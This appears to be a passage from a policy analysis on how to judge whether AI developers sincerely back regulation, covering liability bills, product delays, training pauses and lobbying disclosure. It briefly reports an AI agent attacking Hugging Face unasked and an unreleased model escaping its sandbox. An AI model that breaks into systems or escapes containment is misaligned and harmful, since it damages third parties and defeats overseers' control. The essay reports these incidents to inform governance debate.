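Suppose being trusted is worth $2 billion to each developer. Only the careful one would accept liability for the full damage. If neither could lose more than $10 billion, both would accept liability, and we could no longer tell from their acceptance which one is careful.

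Google's parent company and Microsoft are each worth trillions of dollars, so a court could collect far more from them than from a start-up. They would therefore risk more than a small developer by backing a law on catastrophic harm. Legislators could narrow the difference by requiring insurance, since a developer would then pay for its risks every year, before any disaster. A small developer that supported compulsory insurance would give up some of the protection that bankruptcy offers. But private insurers would be unlikely to cover anything close to $1 trillion.

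### Other reasons to accept liability

A company may accept liability because it trusts its product, not because it supports regulation. Manufacturers likewise offer long guarantees when they expect few repairs. The company may also be wrong about its product. A developer that puts its chance of disaster at 0.1% when the true figure is 5% will accept liability as readily as a careful one.

Rich companies can also use liability to raise their rivals' costs, because a $200 million lawsuit that a large developer could easily afford might ruin a small one. But liability for a catastrophe threatens the larger company more, because it has more to lose.

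Accepting liability can also help a company sell its product. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produced. Customers worried about such claims had more reason to buy. Since all four made the promise, it does little to distinguish them.

For other harms, however, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, says that frontier developers use contracts with other businesses to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies. If a developer praises liability in public but shifts it to customers by contract, the contract is better evidence of what the developer will accept than its public statements.

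Some people favour liability because they don't want new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants companies to pay for the damage they cause but objected to using liability as an argument against regulation (Marcus, 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*). A company could adopt Bessent's position to avoid inspection, so its support for liability does not show that it supports regulation.

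Supporting "existing law" may also commit a developer to very little, because nobody knows how much that law covers. Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent (a model that acts on its own) causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent. Stanciuc also reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable.

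A developer's view of bills that close such gaps is more informative. California's AB 316 proposed to stop anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, partly because it would increase liability. Trade groups represent many companies, so their opposition does not show what any one developer wanted.

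### Four ways the law can treat a developer

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026) reports in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. How easily Hugging Face could recover its losses would depend on which kind of liability applied.

Under fault-based liability, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, for example by leaving the agent unwatched. Under strict liability, it would only have to prove that OpenAI's agent caused the loss. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro argued that they should treat advanced AI the same way because no developer can remove all of its risk to digital infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute added that victims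 can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence.

Product liability is often a compromise between the two, in which the victim has to show that the product was defective. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would have courts consider whether humans could control the AI model, how well the developer had secured it, and how rigorously the developer had tested it before release. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

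A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the "carrot", ordinary lawsuits the "stick", and a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly the "net". A safe harbour can improve safety if companies have to do something new to qualify. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their products. PYMNTS reported that developers would also have to publish the model's main design specifications and a model card, which describes the model.

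Governments can also punish a company for breaking a safety rule even if no one has been hurt. Under the Great American AI Act, for example, developers that broke the rules would face fines and court orders, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

| Legal arrangement | When the developer pays | What its support suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | When its carelessness causes harm | Little, unless it is turning down an exemption |
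| Strict liability | When it causes harm, however careful it was | Confidence in its safety, if it could afford the damages |
| Safe harbour | When it causes harm and has not met the conditions | A wish for protection, unless the conditions are demanding |
| Enforcement before harm | When it breaks a rule, even if nobody is hurt | Acceptance of outside control |

Enforcement before harm is the best answer to the bankruptcy problem, because a company can pay a fine or obey an order while it still has money. But supporting such enforcement does not necessarily mean accepting liability to victims. Illinois's SB 315, for example, leaves enforcement to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency and does not let private citizens sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

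Companies sometimes offer to accept regulation in return for protection from lawsuits. In June 1997 the largest American tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept some FDA regulation. In return, they wanted Congress to limit lawsuits, including by ending class actions. A Senate bill the next year raised the payments to $516 billion and offered much less protection. The companies withdrew their support and campaigned against the bill, which failed. We can't tell how much the lost protection mattered, because the bill also raised the payments, but the companies' acceptance of regulation clearly depended on the rest of the deal.

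### Illinois's SB 3444

OpenAI supported a safe harbour for catastrophes in Illinois's SB 3444. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

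To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety tests at the time of release. The plan had to summarise the developer's tests, its thresholds for serious risk and its precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer also had to state in the plan whether it would use outside assessors, but could answer that it would not. None of these conditions applied if the developer could not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

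The safe harbour applied only to the largest disasters. If a careless developer's model acted on its own and seriously injured 99 people, the victims could still sue under ordinary law, but if it seriously injured 100, the developer could escape liability altogether. The safe harbour would therefore have protected a careless developer better against a catastrophe than against a smaller accident, even though the threat of bankruptcy already weakens liability most for catastrophes.

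Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI told Wired it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Wired also broke the news of Anthropic's opposition to the bill. OpenAI told Munis that it strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, and that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

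There is a reasonable argument for a safe harbour of this kind, since the threat of one ruinous lawsuit might keep a useful product off the market, and protection might persuade developers to take precautions they would otherwise skip. But under SB 3444, Illinois would have given up its citizens' right to sue in return for few precautions that OpenAI was not already taking. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety plans. The Illinois bill also let a developer with a similar plan qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, and OpenAI had already signed the EU code.

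Two law professors criticised the bill in interviews with Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that people harmed by highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness in law, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

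Anthropic said a good transparency law should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It had published similar safety documents and signed the same EU code, so SB 3444 would probably have protected it too. By opposing the bill, Anthropic turned down a benefit that OpenAI, its main competitor, wanted. But the experts Munis consulted already thought the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic was not giving up much, and it could expect its opposition to make it look better than OpenAI.

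Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers of frontier models and large chatbot providers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Munis reported that developers would also have been liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This is real liability, but it would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a mass-market product. Supporting the bill is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than supporting equal liability for the kinds of harm Anthropic's own customers are likely to cause.

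SB 3444 never reached a vote, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times. On 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is evidence that it wanted protection from lawsuits over catastrophic harm and was willing to take public criticism to get it. OpenAI would have gained from the bill and given up almost nothing, so its support gives us no reason to think it sincerely supports safety rules, though a company could want both the protection and the rules.

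### What Anthropic and OpenAI now say about lawsuits

Amodei rejected a safe harbour in his November 2026 essay. He wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI laws. He also disagreed with people who think liability is enough on its own, and asked for regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points.

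In 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before any harm, and instead to hold developers liable if a catastrophe occurred and their safety plans had been inadequate. In his essay, Amodei asks for stricter rules, with mandatory testing before harm as well as lawsuits afterwards.

Careless companies can already be liable under existing law, so Anthropic gives up little through Amodei's statement. It gives up more if Congress might otherwise protect developers from liability in exchange for obeying a new federal law, because the statement makes it harder for Anthropic to ask for that protection or quietly accept it. The only penalty for breaking this promise, though, would be embarrassment.

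Amodei's position that responsibility should depend on fault also leaves open how much a developer should pay. Suppose criminals use a model to cause $10 billion in damage, and a court finds the developer 20% at fault. If each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $2 billion, and the victims may never collect the rest from the criminals. Under joint and several liability, which the Future of Life Institute proposed, the victims could collect the full $10 billion from the developer, which would then have to recover the criminals' share itself.

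OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, published less than two weeks after SB 3444 stalled, said that liability laws should keep companies accountable for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may think that SB 3444 was not a blanket safe harbour because developers had to meet conditions.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, called OpenAI's principle "a stance rather than a standard". The blueprint does not define a severe harm or specify how careful a developer must be or who could sue. It also leaves open whether obeying the federal rules would protect a developer from lawsuits or only help show it had been careful. Amodei answered that last question against his own company's interest. OpenAI could make its position equally clear by saying whether it would still support a law like SB 3444.

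OpenAI's support for preemption adds to the uncertainty. Most injury lawsuits in the United States rest on state law, and OpenAI asks Congress in the blueprint to displace state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". Depending on its wording, such a clause could block some lawsuits as well as state regulations. Khan warned that Congress would have to define the phrase precisely or leave the courts to do so.

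### The House draft on suing AI developers

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm their agents caused, even if the developers had taken reasonable care.

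The draft goes further than Amodei's principles, and much further than SB 3444. Suppose an agent, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and causes $2 billion in damage. The table shows whether its developer would have to pay, assuming the developer had met SB 3444's conditions on publishing and following a safety plan.

| Developer's conduct | SB 3444 | Amodei's principles | CLAIM Act draft |
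|---|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | No | No | Yes |
| Careless but not reckless | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's blueprint does not say enough to fill in a column of its own.

Amodei published his principles nearly eight weeks after Trahan released her draft, and they would still let a careful developer avoid paying for harm. He may have good reasons for preferring them. A developer that has already taken every sensible precaution can do little more to prevent an accident except delay a release or decide not to build the model, and strict liability gives it a reason to consider those options. Endorsing the CLAIM Act would be much better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its opposition to SB 3444, because Anthropic would be accepting a cost that its current position avoids.

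A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to Amodei's position in one respect. Stanciuc reported that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. But it includes criminal as well as civil liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). If prosecutors could charge individual managers, the law might deter them even when their company couldn't pay the damages.

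Companies may soon have to take positions on bills with a better chance of passing. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing legislation on company liability for when they take control of Congress in January 2027. Developers can prepare by lobbying for a safe harbour or a low cap on damages, and either request would show how much liability they are really willing to accept.

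## Test three: does the firm accept delay to its own products?

A developer that delays a product loses sales immediately, whereas liability costs it money only if something goes wrong. How many sales it loses depends largely on whether its competitors also wait.

Suppose a developer holds back a new model for six weeks, deferring $600 million in sales. It makes most of those sales later but permanently loses $120 million, because a newer model will still replace this one on schedule. If the developer waits alone, it also loses customers worth $500 million to its competitors.

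| | Developer waits alone | Every developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales it never recovers | $120 million | $120 million |
| Customers it loses to competitors | $500 million | None |
| Price of the delay | $620 million | $120 million |

A developer that campaigns for a rule delaying everyone offers to pay about a fifth of what waiting alone would cost it. If being believed sincere is worth $200 million to the developer, it would back the common rule even if it were entirely self-serving, but it would wait alone only if it valued the public result at $420 million or more.

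A common rule can also protect the leading developer. If competitors were about to catch up and the rule preserved a lead worth $200 million, that developer would end up $80 million better off.

A developer that refuses to delay a product unless its competitors do too may still sincerely support regulation. If its customers would move to a similar model with weaker safeguards, the delay would cost the developer $620 million without making anyone safer, so even a sincere company would have little reason to accept it.

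### Four checks on a delay

1. Would the delay have happened anyway? Developers train large models in cycles, with gaps between them, and a company that is short of computing power may be unable to run a new model for customers even if it wants to.
2. Did other work continue? A company that stops one training run but keeps improving its methods can make up much of the lost time.
3. Who can confirm it? Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but they can't see whether a company has stopped training one.
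4. Can the company reverse it? Nobody can give back six weeks that have already passed, but a company can drop a policy of waiting before the policy becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's first Claude

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report, treats Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic trained the first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a rush of competing products. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it was no longer far ahead of what the public could use. The report classes the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it held the model back. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

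CSET thought the signal had mostly failed, since Anthropic explained its decision in the middle of a long document on its website and few people noticed. But the lack of publicity makes the decision better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could not have expected to improve its reputation much with something it barely mentioned.

The size of the sacrifice is less certain. In 2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, and Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was. It was also a young research company, and a consumer launch would have been a large undertaking for it.

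The decision is even weaker evidence about Anthropic today. Some people who dealt with the company in its early years came away believing that it would never release a model more capable than its competitors' best. It now competes for the lead. This may be an example of what Patell and Guest called the power shift problem, because being first is worth far more in 2026 than it was in 2022.

### Limited access to Mythos

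On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap* says that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. It gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

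The public therefore waited about two months. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reported that some observers suspected Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model and could release it only after signing new deals for more. If so, the delay cost Anthropic very little, because it could not have sold the model widely anyway. Anthropic's records of its computing power in April would help settle this, but outsiders don't have them.

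Anthropic also benefited from the delay. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its capabilities, and the companies in Project Glasswing could try Mythos early. The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will hold back a product, and the evidence would be stronger if we could rule out the shortage of computing power as a reason.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also delayed its own models, in its case after things went wrong. In August 2026 it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). From 20 September it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. It reportedly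 also scrapped a new model's release that month (Moveable Feed, *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question*, 2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They are probably right, because the pause covered much more of OpenAI's work than a delay to one training run would have, and no competitor had agreed to stop.

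But a company whose model has just escaped also has selfish reasons to stop. A second escape could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a government order. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. If OpenAI used its idle training chips to serve paying customers, the pause cost it less than it appeared to.

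The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop work when it sees a serious danger, but weaker evidence that it would support a rule requiring companies to stop, because a company that opposed regulation might also have paused to avoid provoking it.

### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

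Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was therefore asking for a delay much closer to the $120 million one in the example than to the $620 million one.

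Within hours, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to bring in independent evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Microsoft head Satya Nadella backed the essay just as quickly, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, disagreed.

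Two days later President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy", which made supporting it politically risky. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, noted that neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in its defence. Grech, who admires Amodei's stand, called their silence cowardice and said that Musk had given up nothing by replying as he did.

That was a fair criticism of both men on 17 September, but Altman has done more since. OpenAI paused its largest training runs three days later, brought in evaluators in November and proposed limits of its own. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so supporting limits was politically safer than in September. xAI has taken no comparable step on record. Musk signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and he founded xAI the same year.

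### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary measures alongside his proposals for a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Parekh describe the main ones:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment.
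- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams may still use it.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

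Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This removes the selfish explanation that could account for OpenAI's pauses, but makes it more plausible that the pause changed little. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

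Amodei's claim is at least specific enough to check. If Anthropic had planned to start in November, its schedules and reservations of computing power will show it, and METR's staff inside the company could ask to see them. The pause in releases is easier to believe because Constantin reports that some launches had already been delayed.

Anthropic kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research, so it could use the six weeks to prepare a better training run. The staff transfers make it harder to catch up this way, because they included several of the most senior people working on capabilities. A company that wanted to recover the lost time quickly would not have moved them.

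The 14-day wait would be hard to check, even from inside the company. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and a tool that a safety team builds with the new model may also help the people designing the next one.

Anthropic can reverse most of these measures. Parekh notes that Amodei called them experiments rather than permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause (TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026)). But it said it would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

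The publicity was much greater than in 2022. Amodei made his announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the delay will end around when a new Congress takes office and starts work on AI bills. Anthropic therefore had an unusually strong reason to look responsible. It probably gave up more money than it did by holding back the first Claude, but it could also expect far more in return. The November measures are moderate evidence of sincerity. The staff transfers are the most convincing of them because they are expensive, hard to undo quickly and of little use to a company that only wanted a headline.

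Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's wider record in a similar way. Amodei claimed that the company had often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and has sometimes had little choice.

### The law Amodei wants

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, admit embedded evaluators, and submit to testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The government could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements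 in safety.

These principles are stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic's staff had given to congressional offices. Amodei now asks for licensed testers instead of self-certified ones, and for models to be blocked through a "well-defined administrative process" instead of a court order. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas. But a list of principles is easier to write than a bill, and legislators can't yet compare the details.

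He wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company that sincerely wanted a long wait but feared losing customers might well adopt a short one on its own and ask for a law requiring a long one of everybody. A self-serving company with a lead to protect might do the same, so we can't tell from the gap between 14 days and 60 which kind of company Anthropic is.

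Anthropic could make its position more informative by offering to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google agreed to do the same. It would then lose few customers to them by waiting, and could not easily cite competition as a reason for backing out. But such an agreement might be illegal. The four carmakers that made a deal with California faced an antitrust investigation, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

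### How much time the measures would gain

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous AI. In his group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thought the model slightly underestimated this effect. He estimated that the waiting periods would cause a longer delay.

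| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | The wait stays in place throughout the period of fastest progress |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | The wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small |

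These figures are medians. Lifland stressed that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and he called the assumptions behind them generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could release several small improvements without triggering it.

A short wait before researchers use each new model can matter more than a long delay to a single training run, because the wait recurs with every model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much work as they would in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. After six new models, they have lost about 14 days.

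The loss also grows as models become more useful. If a new model doubled the speed of research, each 14-day wait would set research back by seven days. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes that much of the acceleration comes from AI itself (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Anthropic is therefore likely to lose more from the waiting period with each new model. Still observing it in a year would be better evidence of sincerity than adopting it now.

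Lifland's estimates are about when dangerous AI will arrive, not Anthropic's profits, but they help show how much the company gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may wait six weeks longer for the next model, but if Anthropic's research falls only a few days behind, its long-term position suffers much less than Amodei's comparison suggests. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and the forecast does not measure those benefits.

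Lifland supported most of Amodei's principles but thought they did not go nearly far enough. He believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but this policy disagreement does not show that his support for milder rules is insincere.

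### Anthropic's share price on the day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November and closed at $106.45, ABC News reported. A single day's rise can't show that investors expected the delay to be profitable, and therefore that it was no sacrifice.

金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked that morning's rise to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. The wider market also rose that day, with the Nasdaq Composite up 1.45% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)). Anthropic's shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei had published anything (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)).

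An event study can't separate these influences, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the essay. A $620 million loss from the delay would also be about 0.05% of the $1.32 trillion at which 金融界 valued the company that morning, and no method could detect that in a share price that jumps by more than 10% two days in a row. The essay also contained a full legislative programme, so even a clear reaction might have had nothing to do with the delay.

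### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models may become, which would delay any developer that reached the limit before it had adequate safeguards. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers promise not to cross shared limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Altman backed the idea, according to C-Level Folha's *Cientista da OpenAI propõe limitar uso de IA no setor* (2026). Eight days later he and Brockman called for developers to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

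Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief reported that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

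OpenAI made a small sacrifice by publishing these figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors where the company stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked it for sharing them at "a real cost to itself". The limits themselves will require no sacrifice from OpenAI until it names a number and stops when it gets there. The Rupture Brief also found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays, so each company would be checking its own compliance.

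Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that a cap on pretraining alone would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning.

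Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, rewards a model for good results and can make it much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning might be the more dangerous path. Each company also calculates loss on its own private code, so the same number can mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

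An outside estimate suggests that the gap Kaplan identified is real but would not make the limit useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov said was far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining might also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

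Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but his objections apply to a limit that would bind his own company too, and Ivanov's figures partly support them. It would be more worrying if Anthropic kept finding fault with every measure others proposed. Kaplan suggested outside evaluators as part of the answer, who would make any limit harder to evade.

### Who would gain from each measure

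Anthropic's own delay and its 14-day wait help its competitors, which can use their own newest models for research immediately, so it is hard to describe these measures as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

The effect of a legal waiting period would depend on its wording. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", but legislators would have to decide which models to compare them with. If each new model were compared with the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would keep its lead. If it were compared with the best model anyone had built, only the leader would wait and the others could catch up. A leading company that supported the second wording would give much better evidence of its sincerity.

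A limit on loss would favour companies that are better at reinforcement learning than at pretraining, and companies that are still some way from the limit. The published figures aren't comparable, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is one of these companies. A rule that blocked models until safety had improved would favour companies with large safety teams, and Anthropic had just expanded its own.

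Amodei defended wanting to stay ahead on principle, arguing that Anthropic can more effectively draw other companies towards better safety practices when it leads, although he accepted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right, Anthropic would prefer rules that preserved its lead whether it was sincere or self-serving, so legislators could infer very little about its sincerity from that preference.

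### What the other four companies have accepted

Google, Microsoft and xAI have supported slowing down in general, but there is no record of any of them delaying its own products in response to either essay. Hassabis backed the September essay on behalf of Google DeepMind. On 29 November, the day before Amodei proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reported. A waiting period would therefore hold back Google's own models, so the company's response to a bill containing one will be better evidence of its sincerity than Hassabis's endorsement.

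Nadella's support cost Microsoft less than a similar promise would cost Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft earns much of its money by renting out computing power and selling software, and customers would keep paying for both while they waited for newer models. The only evidence for xAI is Musk's three-word statement.

Meta has not publicly taken a position on either of Amodei's essays or on OpenAI's limits, so we can't yet apply this test to it.

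## Test four: does the firm disclose its lobbying, and does it match its public position?

The fourth test is whether a company publishes what its lobbyists ask for, and whether those requests match its public statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all publicly endorsed slower AI development, but their companies also lobby legislators in private, where they may ask for something different.

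Disclosure costs a company little if its lobbying matches its public position. Suppose two developers publicly support mandatory audits, and being believed sincere is worth $20 million to each. Publishing every lobbying letter and proposed amendment would cost each developer $1 million in staff time. The first has asked for audits in private too, so it gains $19 million by publishing. The second has privately asked legislators for an amendment that drops the audits. Publishing its letters would destroy the reputation it wanted and might also defeat the amendment, so it keeps them secret.

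The test catches companies that say one thing and lobby for another, but it can't detect every self-serving supporter. A company that wants a rule because it will hurt competitors can lobby for it openly, and a company that admits it opposes all regulation can also publish everything. Disclosure is mainly useful for checking the other three tests, because an endorsement is much weaker evidence of sincerity if the company is quietly working against the same bill.

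Companies rarely publish all their lobbying, so one company's silence is only weak evidence that it has something to hide, even if publishing would do an honest company little harm. Honest companies also have reasons for confidentiality. A congressional office may have asked for advice in private, and a company that publishes the least it would accept in a negotiation will probably get no more than that.

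### What American lobbying reports leave out

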